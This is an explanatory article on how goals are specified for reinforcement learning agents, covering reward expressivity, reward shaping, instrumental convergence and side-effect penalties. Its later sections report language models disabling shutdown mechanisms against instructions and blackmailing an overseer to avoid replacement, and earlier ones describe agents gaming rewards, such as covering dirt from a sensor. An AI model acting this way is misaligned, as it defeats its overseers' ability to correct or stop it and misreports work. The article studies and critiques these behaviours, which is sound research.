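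1. LL visits both streets, so it can be optimal only if left is a best choice on each of them. This means that Q*(1, L) = V*(1) and Q*(2, L) = V*(2).
2. By the same argument for RR, Q*(1, R) = V*(1) and Q*(2, R) = V*(2).
3. Both sides are therefore best choices on both streets. A policy that makes a best choice in every state is optimal, so LR and RL are optimal too.

No Markov reward can make exactly LL and RR optimal. Such a reward determines the best actions on each street separately, but the task depends on how the two choices relate. Abel and colleagues prove this for the opposite task, in which the agent must act differently in the two states. Swapping the names of the actions in one state turns their task into this one. They also give a larger example, in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction as long as it always moves in the same one.

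One might ask for less, and let LL and RR earn different returns as long as both earn more than LR and RL. This fails as well. Each street contributes its own share to the return, whatever the car does on the other one, so

J(LL) + J(RR) = J(LR) + J(RL)

The acceptable pair and the unacceptable pair have the same total return, so at least one acceptable policy does no better than an unacceptable one. The weaker demand helps with other tasks. Suppose the car only has to keep left on at least one street, so that RR is the only bad policy. If the three good policies must earn the same return, the equation gives RR that return too, but if their returns may differ, a reward of 1 for each street where the car keeps left is enough.

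A memory variable also solves the original problem. If the world records which side the car used on the previous street, the designer can give a reward of 1 whenever the car uses that side again. The best policy is to pick a side and keep to it. A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the fault lies in the world's states, which contained too little information, and not in rewards. Abel and colleagues hold the states fixed on purpose, because a designer often has to work with the states available. Adding to them also requires knowing in advance which part of the past will matter.

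### Finding a reward when one exists

The return of a policy is a weighted sum of rewards. The weight of each state and action is the discounted number of times the policy is expected to use that pair. Once the designer has calculated these weights, every comparison between two policies is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards, and linear programming can solve a set of those. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm of Abel and colleagues works as follows:

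1. List the "fringe", which consists of every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
2. Require all acceptable policies to have the same return.
3. Require that return to exceed the return of each fringe policy by at least ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above zero, these rewards express the task, and otherwise no Markov reward does.

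The algorithm only needs to compare the acceptable policies with the fringe. Any policy that is not optimal can be made optimal through a series of improvements, each changing the action in one state, and a series that starts from an unacceptable policy must pass through the fringe before it reaches an acceptable one. For the car, the two inequalities add up to 0 ≥ 2ε, so the algorithm correctly reports that no reward exists.

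The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the length of Alice's list, but that list can be very long. A world with 100 states and two actions has 2¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, and a loosely defined task may accept a large share of them. The problem also becomes NP-hard if the rewards can take only finitely many values, such as 0 and 1.

To see how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small worlds, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets are not much like the tasks people assign, so these results are weak evidence of how often a real designer would run into the problem. A further theorem, which may matter more in practice, shows that a task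 can have a suitable reward in each of two worlds without any single reward that works in both, so Alice may need to know which world Bob will be in.

### The axioms behind the hypothesis

Bowling and colleagues look for the exact conditions under which the hypothesis is true. They treat a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, and show that a Markov reward can represent it if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility:

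- **Completeness:** of any two distributions, one is at least as good as the other.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportions, never changes which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

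These four axioms are enough for a reward that depends on the whole history. The reward at each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. To make the reward depend only on the current step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. It requires that putting the same step t before two possible futures multiplies the difference in their values by a discount factor γ(t), which is between 0 and 1 and may vary from step to step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* similarly shows that a plain sum of rewards is enough only under an additional axiom.

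The car breaks the fifth axiom. The better side on the second street is whichever side it used on the first, so changing the first choice reverses which future is better. A factor of zero or more can shrink the difference between two futures but can't reverse it.

The completeness axiom is also restrictive. It allows an agent to have no preference between an apple and a banana, but not to be unable to compare justice with mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that accepting the reward hypothesis rules out goals whose values cannot be compared or measured on one scale.

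A limit on expected cost breaks independence. The three routes have rewards of 10, 13 and 18 and expected costs of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the limit is 0.5. The second route is better than the third because the third exceeds the limit. Mixing each of these two half and half with the first route gives average rewards of 11.5 and 14. Both mixtures are within the limit, so the preference reverses. Memory does not help, because whether one run across the playground is acceptable depends on how likely the other runs were, and a record of this run does not contain that.

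### Several objectives, risk and possibility

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study tasks that combine several rewards. They count a task as expressed only if a single Markov reward ranks all policies in the right order, and they prove that this is possible only when the task amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Apart from degenerate cases, their theorem excludes all of the following:

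- satisfying a first objective as well as possible and using the next one only to break ties
- making the worst-served objective as good as possible
- reaching as many thresholds as possible
- maximising one reward once another has reached a threshold

Three of these are the ways earlier sections described of handling constraints and conflicts between constraints, so a designer who wants one of the three usually needs a different learning algorithm. Skalse and Abate cite several.

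Their second result concerns risk. A cautious designer may prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average, 5.5. Economists represent such caution by applying a concave function, such as the square root, to the total. The certain option is then worth 2.24 and the gamble 1.66 on average. But if γ is at least 0.5, a Markov reward can only rescale the total or shift it by a constant, if the transformation must hold across all conceivable histories. Under a concave function, the value of one more unit depends on how much the agent already has, and a Markov reward cannot take that into account unless the state records it. Adding the running total to the state would fix this, though the state must also include the time if later rewards count less.

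Bowling and colleagues give an example in which the agent is penalised for variance in its total reward. The agent first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1 for itself. If the penalty is large, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. The agent again needs memory to do this, and once it has memory, a Markov reward can make the policy optimal. Reproducing the designer's whole ranking is harder. Suppose a distribution's score is its mean minus four times its variance. A certain 1 then scores 1, a certain 0 scores 0, and a coin toss between them scores −0.5. This violates independence, which requires a mixture of a certain 1 and a certain 0 to rank above a certain 0.

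Some instructions concern what an agent *could* do. "You should always be able to return to the start" requires the robot to avoid places from which it couldn't return, even if it never actually goes back. Skalse and Abate call these modal tasks. For any one world, the designer can list the states that have a way back and write an ordinary reward from that list. But no single reward expresses a modal task in every world, unless the task only appears to depend on the world's dynamics. For example, a door that locks behind the robot in one building may open from both sides in another, which changes the list. Making the list also requires detailed knowledge of the world, and designers often use reinforcement learning to avoid needing that knowledge.

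A reward does not need to rank every policy if only the best one matters. If that policy is deterministic and needs no memory, the +1 and −1 reward always works. However, Skalse and Abate argue that learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex world, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. For example, the +1 and −1 reward penalises a robot equally for pausing in a corridor and for driving off a staircase, if neither was the prescribed action. A designer who knew the best policy well enough to write that reward would also have little need for learning.

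### What deeper sequences require of an agent

An agent can also receive a goal as input instead of a reward. Richens and colleagues study such agents, whose policy maps a goal and the history so far to an action. A simple goal in their paper is a set of states and actions to reach now, in the next step or eventually. A sequential goal ⟨φ₁, …, φₙ⟩ is a list of such goals to achieve in order, and n is its depth. A composite goal offers a choice between sequences. For example, a maintenance robot may either carry out the steps of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault.

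No real agent achieves every goal as often as possible, so the paper allows a failure rate δ. For every composite goal of depth up to n, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best that any policy could achieve. The theorem then states that the agent's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P in the world, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

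A complete set of transition probabilities is a world model, in the sense that someone could use it to simulate the world. For a transition with P = 0.5, the formula gives these limits on the error:

| Depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.32 | no useful limit |
| 101 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1,001 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

If an agent completes sequences of a thousand sub-goals even a tenth as often as the best possible agent, it must contain a fairly accurate model.

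The proof recovers the probabilities from the agent's choices between goals. Suppose a worn door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent can pursue either of two goals over 100 pushes: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. An optimal agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and switches when r reaches 70, because "at most r" is then more likely. The switching point therefore gives an estimate of the probability. Deeper goals allow more pushes, which makes the estimate finer. An agent with δ above zero may switch somewhat too early or too late, which increases the error.

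No such result holds for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy can be optimal for every next-step goal and still reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. To make a door open on the next step, the agent has to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

They also tested the method on agents trained in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. At every depth, these agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for them. The extracted models were still accurate on average, and the average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

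Richens and colleagues conclude that no agent can become general without learning a model of its world, even if its designers never gave it a separate component for one. The proof requires competence on only n fairly simple composite goals, so its assumption is weaker than it looks. But those goals are bets on how often something happens, so setting them is close to asking the agent for the probability directly. An agent could be very good at long household tasks but poor at such bets, and the theorem would not apply to it. The theorem also assumes a finite world that the agent observes completely, where the probabilities never change and every state can be reached from every other. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information in a model, but not that the agent uses the model to plan.

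The authors suggest extracting such models to check the plans of capable agents before they act. The models should be most accurate for the agents that handle long tasks best, and those agents' plans most need checking. Relative to an event's probability, the models are least reliable when the event is rare. For a one-in-a-thousand accident, with n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error in the probability can be as large as 0.0047. An agent that meets the theorem's standard may therefore act as if the accident never happened, or as if it were more than five times as likely as it is.

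## When sub-goals are pursued for their own sake

A reward of 1 for bringing coffee to the office and 0 for everything else describes the task correctly, but an agent that learns by trial and error learns nothing from it until it has brought coffee once by luck. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested agents that had to find a key in a small grid, unlock a door and walk to a goal square. Agents rewarded only at the goal square succeeded in 2.3% of their last hundred training attempts, while agents that also received hand-written bonuses succeeded in all of theirs.

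Giving an agent a bonus for reaching a sub-goal is called reward shaping. The bonus makes the sub-goal valuable to the agent whether or not it leads to the goal. This changes the task, and the best policy for the new task may never reach the goal.

### A checkpoint worth circling

Suppose a racing car starts just before a checkpoint, and the discount factor is 0.9. The first step takes the car past the checkpoint and earns 1. From there, two more steps take it over the finish line, which earns 5 and ends the run. Instead of finishing, the car can take a side road back to the start in one step and pass the checkpoint again.

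- **Finish at once:** 1 + 0.9² · 5 = 5.05
- **Circle for ever:** 1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The best policy is to circle for ever. One step after first passing the checkpoint, the car is either about to earn 5 and stop, or back at the start, which is worth 5.26. The same comparison applies on every later lap. Without the bonus, finishing at once would be worth 4.05 and circling would be worth nothing.

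The designer could raise the reward for finishing to 6, which is enough with this discount factor. With a factor of 0.99, however, circling is worth about 50, so finishing would need a reward above 50.

Paying the bonus only once also stops the circling, if the world has a variable that records whether the car has passed the checkpoint. But Wang and colleagues point out that a one-time bonus can still change which route is best. Suppose a gap in the barrier lets the car skip the checkpoint and finish in two steps. Without a bonus, the route through the gap is better, because it is worth 4.5 and the longer route past the checkpoint is worth 4.05. A one-time bonus raises the value of the longer route to 5.05, so the car takes that route instead.

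### The bicycle and the boat

In the best-known early case, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal, described in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. According to their account, quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, they at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because it earned a reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

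OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a similar result in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

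DeepMind (2020) describes the target bonuses as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. This is only partly right, because the game had no separate reward for progress round the course, which made earning the bonuses the agent's whole task. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would mean a good race.

Language models make the same mistake when they write reward functions. In one function that Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote for Wang and colleagues, every step forward gave a reward of 0.02. The agent walked in circles and reached the goal in only about 5% of attempts. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, a very long series of such steps is worth almost 2, whereas the grid's own reward for reaching the goal is at most 1.

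### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot cause this problem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might express how close the state is to the goal. A move from s to s′ then earns the bonus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Moving to a state with a sufficiently higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back incurs a penalty. By the theorem, adding F to the reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potentials the designer chooses.

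The proof, as Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, sets it out, adds up the discounted bonuses along a run from s₀ to s_T:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of every state between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If the run never ends and the potentials are bounded, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) shrinks to zero. If the run ends, the designer makes this term zero by giving the final state a potential of 0. Either way, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the run began. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

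For the racing car, suppose the potential is 1 before the checkpoint, 2 just after it, 3 on the final stretch and 0 once the car has finished.

| Move | Bonus |
|---|---|
| past the checkpoint | 0.9 · 2 − 1 = 0.8 |
| back along the side road | 0.9 · 1 − 2 = −1.1 |
| onto the final stretch | 0.9 · 3 − 2 = 0.7 |
| over the finish line | 0.9 · 0 − 3 = −3 |

Passing the checkpoint still gives an immediate bonus, but the penalty on the side road is slightly larger. One lap is worth 0.8 − 0.9 · 1.1 = −0.19, and with discounting, endless laps add up to −1. The bonuses on the direct route also add up to −1, since 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.7 − 0.81 · 3 = −1.

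| Reward | Finish at once | Circle for ever |
|---|---|---|
| 5 for finishing | 4.05 | 0 |
| the same, plus 1 for each pass of the checkpoint | 5.05 | 5.26 |
| the same as the first, plus the potential-based bonus | 3.05 | −1 |

Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that any other transformation except rescaling the whole reward can lead to a worse policy in some world. Such a transformation may still be harmless in a particular world, as the checkpoint bonus is when finishing earns 6, but the designer needs to know that world well enough to check.

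A potential can also reward a sequence of sub-goals. Klassen describes a grid where the agent must collect four flags in order and then walk to a goal square. If n is the number of flags it has collected and t is an estimate of the steps from start to finish, the potential is −t · (5 − n − 0.5)/5. With t = 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag. The state records how many flags the agent has collected, so returning to an old flag earns nothing.

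### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem concerns which policies are best, not how quickly an agent finds them. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that potential-based bonuses have the same effect on learning as starting the agent with different estimates of how good its actions are. A helpful potential therefore acts like a good first guess, while a misleading one has to be unlearned. Bahrpeyma cautions against assuming that this equivalence carries over to neural networks.

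The designer also has to give every ending the same potential. As *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, each move subtracts the potential that the previous move added, but no move follows the last one to subtract what it added. Suppose the designer multiplies the car's potentials by ten, which the theorem allows, and a crash on the final stretch also ends the run. If the designer gives the crashed car the potential of that stretch, 30, crashing adds 0.9 · 30 = 27 to the return, while finishing adds only 5, so the best policy is to crash. Setting the crashed car's potential to 0 removes the problem.

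Above all, the theorem guarantees that potential-based bonuses preserve the best policies for whatever reward the designer started with, including a wrong one. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated robot in a room with four dirty squares and a bin. The reward counted the squares that a sensor did not register as dirty. The sensor could not see dirt under a rug, so covering dirt earned as much as removing it. Potential-based bonuses guided the robot towards the dirt and, once it was carrying some, towards the bin, but they could not change this. The trained robot covered two dirty squares with rugs and delivered nothing to the bin, yet the sensor passed 23 of a possible 24 squares. This was one agent in one room, but the theorem gives no reason to expect better results elsewhere.

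### Sub-goals that nobody assigned

An agent can also value a sub-goal without receiving a bonus for it. Whether a household robot has to wash plates, sweep the floor or fetch bread, it needs a charged battery and must stay switched on until it has finished.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals, unless their designers took steps against it. In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the idea as a general thesis, now known as instrumental convergence. The thesis, quoted in full in Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show*, is that achieving certain sub-goals makes success more likely for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those sub-goals.

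Thorstad points out that this sentence moves from the claim that resources raise the chance of success for many goals to the separate claim that agents will go after them. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* credits the philosopher Dmitri Gallow with a similar distinction. For example, a spare battery from the neighbour's garage would make a household robot slightly more likely to finish the washing-up. But fetching it takes time, and a robot whose own battery is nearly full may do better to start on the plates. The inference is stronger for an agent like the broom with the cauldron, which maximises its expected score and loses nothing by taking precautions.

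### Counting the goals that favour staying on

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), Turner and colleagues formalised the thesis mathematically by asking how many of the possible reward functions make a given action optimal.

Suppose a robot can let someone switch it off, or stay on and settle permanently in the kitchen, the hall or the garden. The robot is so patient that only its final state matters. If each of the four outcomes gets a random reward from the same distribution, each is equally likely to have the highest. Staying on is optimal with probability 75%, because three of the four outcomes involve staying on. With 99 places to settle instead of three, the probability is 99%.

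The general theorem uses a symmetry instead of a simple count. If the outcomes available after staying on include a relabelled copy of those available after switching off, the designer can take any reward function and shuffle its values among the states in every possible way. Staying on is then optimal in at least as many of the shuffled versions as switching off. The argument relies on several premises:

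- The world has finitely many states, and the agent observes them completely.
- The agent follows an optimal policy.
- In the result about being switched off, the agent cares almost entirely about the long run.
- No outcome is more likely than another, in advance, to have a high reward.
- Staying on leaves more outcomes open.

The last premise depends on which variables the designer includes. Suppose the robot can also walk to any of the three rooms and switch itself off there. If the variables include the location of a switched-off robot, there are three outcomes with the robot on and three with it off, and the probability that staying on is optimal falls to one half.

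### Objections and replies

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considers an agent with random desires but reaches a more modest conclusion. He finds that such an agent tends to leave less to chance, preserve its desires and keep more choices open. In his view, this gives at best weak support to Bostrom's warning that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

A small example shows why random desires favour certainty. An agent can choose outcome A, outcome B, or a coin toss between C and D, and the value of each outcome is a random number between 0 and 1. The coin toss is worth the average of C and D, which is less likely to be very high than a single random number. The coin toss is therefore the best option with probability 7/24, or about 29%, compared with about 35% each for A and B.

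These tendencies can conflict. A robot that resists being switched off keeps its choices open, but it also gambles, because the attempt may fail. In an online discussion of the paper, Gallow says he doesn't know which tendency would be stronger in a particular decision. He adds that critics should direct their objections at how he distributes probability over desires and explain which distribution they would use instead.

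That question is hard for both sides because nobody assigns goals at random. A designer who wants clean plates chooses a goal that requires the robot to stay on until the plates are clean. If the task ends there, the robot has no reason to stay on afterwards. We can therefore infer little about this goal from the share of random goals that favour staying on.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the claim that a rational agent will protect its goals. They argue that giving up a goal is not a failure to take the means to one's ends, because the agent no longer has that end. Suppose someone plans to reprogram the broom at noon to clean windows. After noon, the broom is not irrational for leaving the cauldron empty. But in the morning, a broom that maximises the probability of a full cauldron at 1 pm compares all its available plans, and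 the one most likely to succeed may involve preventing the reprogramming. The argument is therefore more convincing as an account of what rationality requires than of what a maximiser would do.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin objects that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. On the obvious account, an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely, but whether it does so depends on which alternative it is compared with. A robot with a half-full battery and little time may be more likely to finish the washing-up if it charges for an hour than if it does nothing, but less likely than if it starts immediately.

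A more practical objection is that trained systems do not follow optimal policies. A neural network learns whatever behaviour its training reinforced, which may not include pursuing the reward in new situations. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend to Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) partly answers this objection by extending the result to agents that do not act optimally. The extended result instead requires that changes to the agent's settings can redirect its choices from one outcome to another. A particular training method may lack this property, and the theorem still counts possible settings without estimating which ones training is likely to produce.

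### Tests on language models

Palisade Research tested whether language models would allow a computer to shut down before they had finished a simple task. Its paper *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with it. In some conditions, a model did so in up to 97% of runs. This fits the argument, since nobody had assigned staying on as a goal, but a model needed the computer running to complete its task.

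The rate also depended heavily on the wording and position of the instructions. In 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined an earlier version of the test and found that the resistance disappeared once the prompt made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over the task. On this reading, the models had two conflicting instructions and followed the wrong one.

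Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) placed models in a fictional company that planned to replace them. The models could read emails containing compromising information about the person responsible, and many used it to blackmail that person. In one version, the replacement had the same goals as the model, and most of the models still tried blackmail in some runs. Instrumental reasoning alone does not explain this well, because a replacement with the same goals could continue the work. The models may have valued their own continuation apart from any task, or imitated stories about machines that resist replacement. Anthropic designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the results are weak evidence of how often models would do this in ordinary use.

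A more direct test would keep the wording the same and change only whether staying on helps with the task. For example, in half of the runs, the researchers could tell the model that another copy will finish the remaining problems after the shutdown. If the model resists only when nobody else can finish them, staying on is a means to completing the task. If it resists equally often in both cases, it is not resisting for the sake of the task.

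## What happens to the variables a goal does not mention

Variables that a goal does not list are free to vary within the goal's region. According to a principle in Belenchia's thesis, variables that do not constrain a task's solution space do not change the task. The solution space consists of the states that satisfy the goals and constraints and that the agent can reach. In the light example, the 997 idle switches therefore do not change the task, because the same three switches still turn on the light. Belenchia's preferred measure of how complicated a task is counts only the causal models on a path to the goal, so it gives the same result with or without the idle switches.

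The principle is right about what an agent has to understand to do the task, but the designer may care about other things too. Suppose one of the 997 switches that don't affect the light powers the freezer. The task is still the same. An agent that keeps setting all thousand switches at random until the light comes on will succeed at the task, but about half the time it will leave the freezer off.

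An agent that knows the wiring is unlikely to do this damage, because it gains nothing by flipping the other switches. Leaving a variable out of the goal does the most harm when the agent can gain by changing it.

### The frame problem

In 1969, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described a related difficulty, the frame problem. In a logical description of a kitchen, the statement that an open tap fills the sink does not imply that the plates stay in the rack or that the light stays on. With 20 actions and 100 facts there are 2,000 action-fact pairs, and for most of them someone has to state that the action leaves the fact unchanged. In the driving world, the rule that the car's mass is "unchanged" is such a statement. STRIPS avoids the need for these statements by assuming that a fact stays true unless the action's description deletes it.

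A side effect is a change that an agent causes outside its goal, usually one that the designer would mind. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) calls avoiding side effects a version of the frame problem, because an action can have many effects and nobody can write a penalty for every bad one. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) says only that the two problems are related, which seems more accurate. The frame problem is to predict what an action leaves unchanged, and a correct prediction doesn't give an agent a reason to leave things unchanged. A planner can predict that the shortest way across a hall breaks a vase and still take that route, because its goal doesn't mention the vase.

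The assumption that everything else stays the same is also more accurate as a prediction of what actions do than as a description of what people want. Most actions leave most facts unchanged. But someone who asks for an omelette wants the robot to break some eggs, and does not want it to stop the neighbours from eating their lunch just to keep the lunch unchanged.

### How optimisation uses up what the goal leaves out

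An agent has a reason to change an unlisted variable if this helps with a listed one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out when this makes the designer worse off. Their model has five premises:

1. The designer cares about L attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
2. The attributes share a limit. Raising any of them uses up some of what is available, and lowering any of them frees some.
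3. The assigned objective depends on only some of the attributes, and it rises with each of these.
4. The agent keeps improving the assigned objective until it reaches the highest possible value, or gets as close to it as anyone likes.
5. Nobody changes the objective or stops the agent along the way.

Suppose a household robot divides 10 litres of water a day between washing plates, which gets x litres, and watering houseplants, which gets y. The true value of a day to the owner is ln x + ln y, so each extra litre for either use adds less than the one before. The owner gives the robot a goal that mentions only x, and the robot starts with 1 litre for the plates and 9 for the plants.

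| Water for plates, x | Water for plants, y | True value, ln x + ln y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

The assigned objective rises with each row, but the true value rises only until the split is even. An owner who saw only the first few litres move would conclude that the objective was good.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the agent settles in a final state, every attribute missing from the objective is at its minimum there. If the plants still had some water, the robot could raise x by moving a little of it to the plates, so the robot would not have settled.

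Sometimes the minimum does no harm. If the true value were 2x + y, the owner would want all the water to go to the plates anyway. For any level of value u, however low, the second theorem gives two conditions that together guarantee the agent ends up below u. First, the feasible states worth at least u must form a compact set, which means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or worth less than u. Second, at least one missing attribute must have a low enough minimum. The result holds whichever attributes the objective includes, as long as it leaves one out. The water example meets the second condition because the minimum is 0 litres and the logarithm has no lower limit as y approaches 0.

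The paper also models a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100, and the objective includes only revenue and engagement. If no amount can fall below zero, the system ends with about 7.1 each for revenue and engagement and nothing for the other two. The total is 14.1, compared with a best possible total of 20, with 5 of each. The loss is substantial, but the floor at zero limits it. These numbers are illustrative.

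### When the result fails

The second theorem depends on the form of the true value function. If the owner valued the day at x + y, every division of the water would be worth 10, and leaving the plants out of the goal would do no harm. A high minimum also prevents the worst outcome. If a timer always gives the plants 1 litre, the robot can give the plates at most 9 litres, and the day is worth as much as it was at the start.

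The agent must also gain something by taking from the attribute that the goal leaves out. If the plants had their own barrel of rainwater that was no use for washing plates, the robot would have no reason to empty it. Some attributes even rise together, as when washing the plates also cleans the sink.

Strong optimisation matters just as much. The substate {x ≥ 6} leaves y free without favouring any value of it. A robot that stops as soon as it reaches this goal leaves 4 litres for the plants, for a value of 3.18, but the same substate also contains the state with 9.9 litres for the plates. A robot that maximises the *probability* of having 6 litres may take extra in case of a leak, like the broom with the cauldron. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper and the original paper on quantilizers among works that discuss limiting optimisation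 to protect against wrong objectives.

The last premise is that nobody corrects the agent. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value added by a small increase in it, divided by how much of the shared limit that increase uses up. In the water example, the sensitivities are 1/x and 1/y, which start at 1 and 0.11, so it makes sense to assign the plates. They are equal at 5 litres each, and the owner should then switch the robot off. In general, an objective made up of the most sensitive attributes is safe to pursue for a short distance, after which the designer chooses again.

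This works only if the owner checks often enough. If the robot moves 3 litres between checks, the owner sees it at 4 litres, lets it continue because the plates are still more sensitive, and next sees it at 7, when the value has fallen to 3.04. If it moves 8.9 litres before the first check, the day is worth −0.01. The guarantee also requires the robot to be efficient, giving up an attribute only to gain on the objective. An inefficient robot might pour away most of the plants' water for one extra drop on the plates. If the designer must assume the worst about such a robot, the best choice is to switch it off immediately.

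### Listing more variables

The most direct fix is to add the missing variable to the objective. If the owner assigns ln x + ln y, the robot divides the water evenly between the plates and the plants. But suppose the dog also needs water, z, and the true value is ln x + ln y + ln z. The robot still gives 5 litres each to the plates and the plants, and none to the dog. The theorems apply to any objective that leaves something out, so listing nine attributes out of ten can end as badly as listing one.

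A rough limit does much better than no mention, so the owner has to think of the dog but doesn't need to know exactly how much water it should have. If the owner makes {z < 2} a failure state, the robot gives the dog exactly 2 litres and divides the rest evenly, which is worth 3.47. The best division gives each a third of the water and is worth 3.61.

### Penalising change from a baseline

A designer who cannot list everything can instead ask the agent to leave everything else as it is. In the simplest version, the agent holds every unlisted attribute constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, if the objective values the listed attributes correctly, any gain on the objective is then a real gain. But the agent can't make worthwhile trades. A robot that starts with 1 litre for the plates and 9 for the plants has to leave both as they are, although an even split would be better. They also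 show that holding unlisted attributes constant leads to the best possible state if the designer keeps replacing the objective, each time listing the most and the least sensitive attributes. To do this, the designer has to rank every attribute at every step, including the ones nobody has thought of.

Krakovna and colleagues use a penalty, which lets the agent make some changes. At each step the agent receives

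r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

Here r is the reward for the task, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. The same β should stop a robot from breaking a vase to save a few seconds and allow it to break eggs for an omelette. Suppose the shortcut past the vase is worth 1, the omelette is worth 50, and breaking a vase or the eggs counts as a deviation of 0.5. Any β between 2 and 100 then works. A rule that the robot must always be able to restore the starting state would forbid the omelette, however large its reward.

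The choice of baseline determines which changes count as the agent's doing. Krakovna and colleagues compare three:

| Baseline | The world as it would be if | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| starting state | nothing had changed since the agent began | the agent blocks changes made by others |
| inaction | the agent had never acted | the agent undoes its own good results |
| stepwise inaction | the agent had skipped its latest action | doing nothing may itself be harmful |

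The tests used small grid worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, while the agent has to reach a goal square. Eating the sushi irreversibly changes the world from its starting state. With the starting state as the baseline and a penalty for making states harder to reach, the agent took the dish off the belt, although it could have reached its goal just as quickly without doing so.

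In another world, a vase is about to fall off the end of a belt, and the agent earns 50 for taking it off. If the agent had never acted, the vase would have broken, so a penalty based on the inaction baseline applies at every step the vase stays intact. If the penalty is 1 per step and 18 steps remain, leaving the vase safe earns 32 in total, while putting it back on the belt after one step earns 49. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back.

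An agent with no penalty did well in both worlds, scoring 0.8 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, so the penalty caused the harm.

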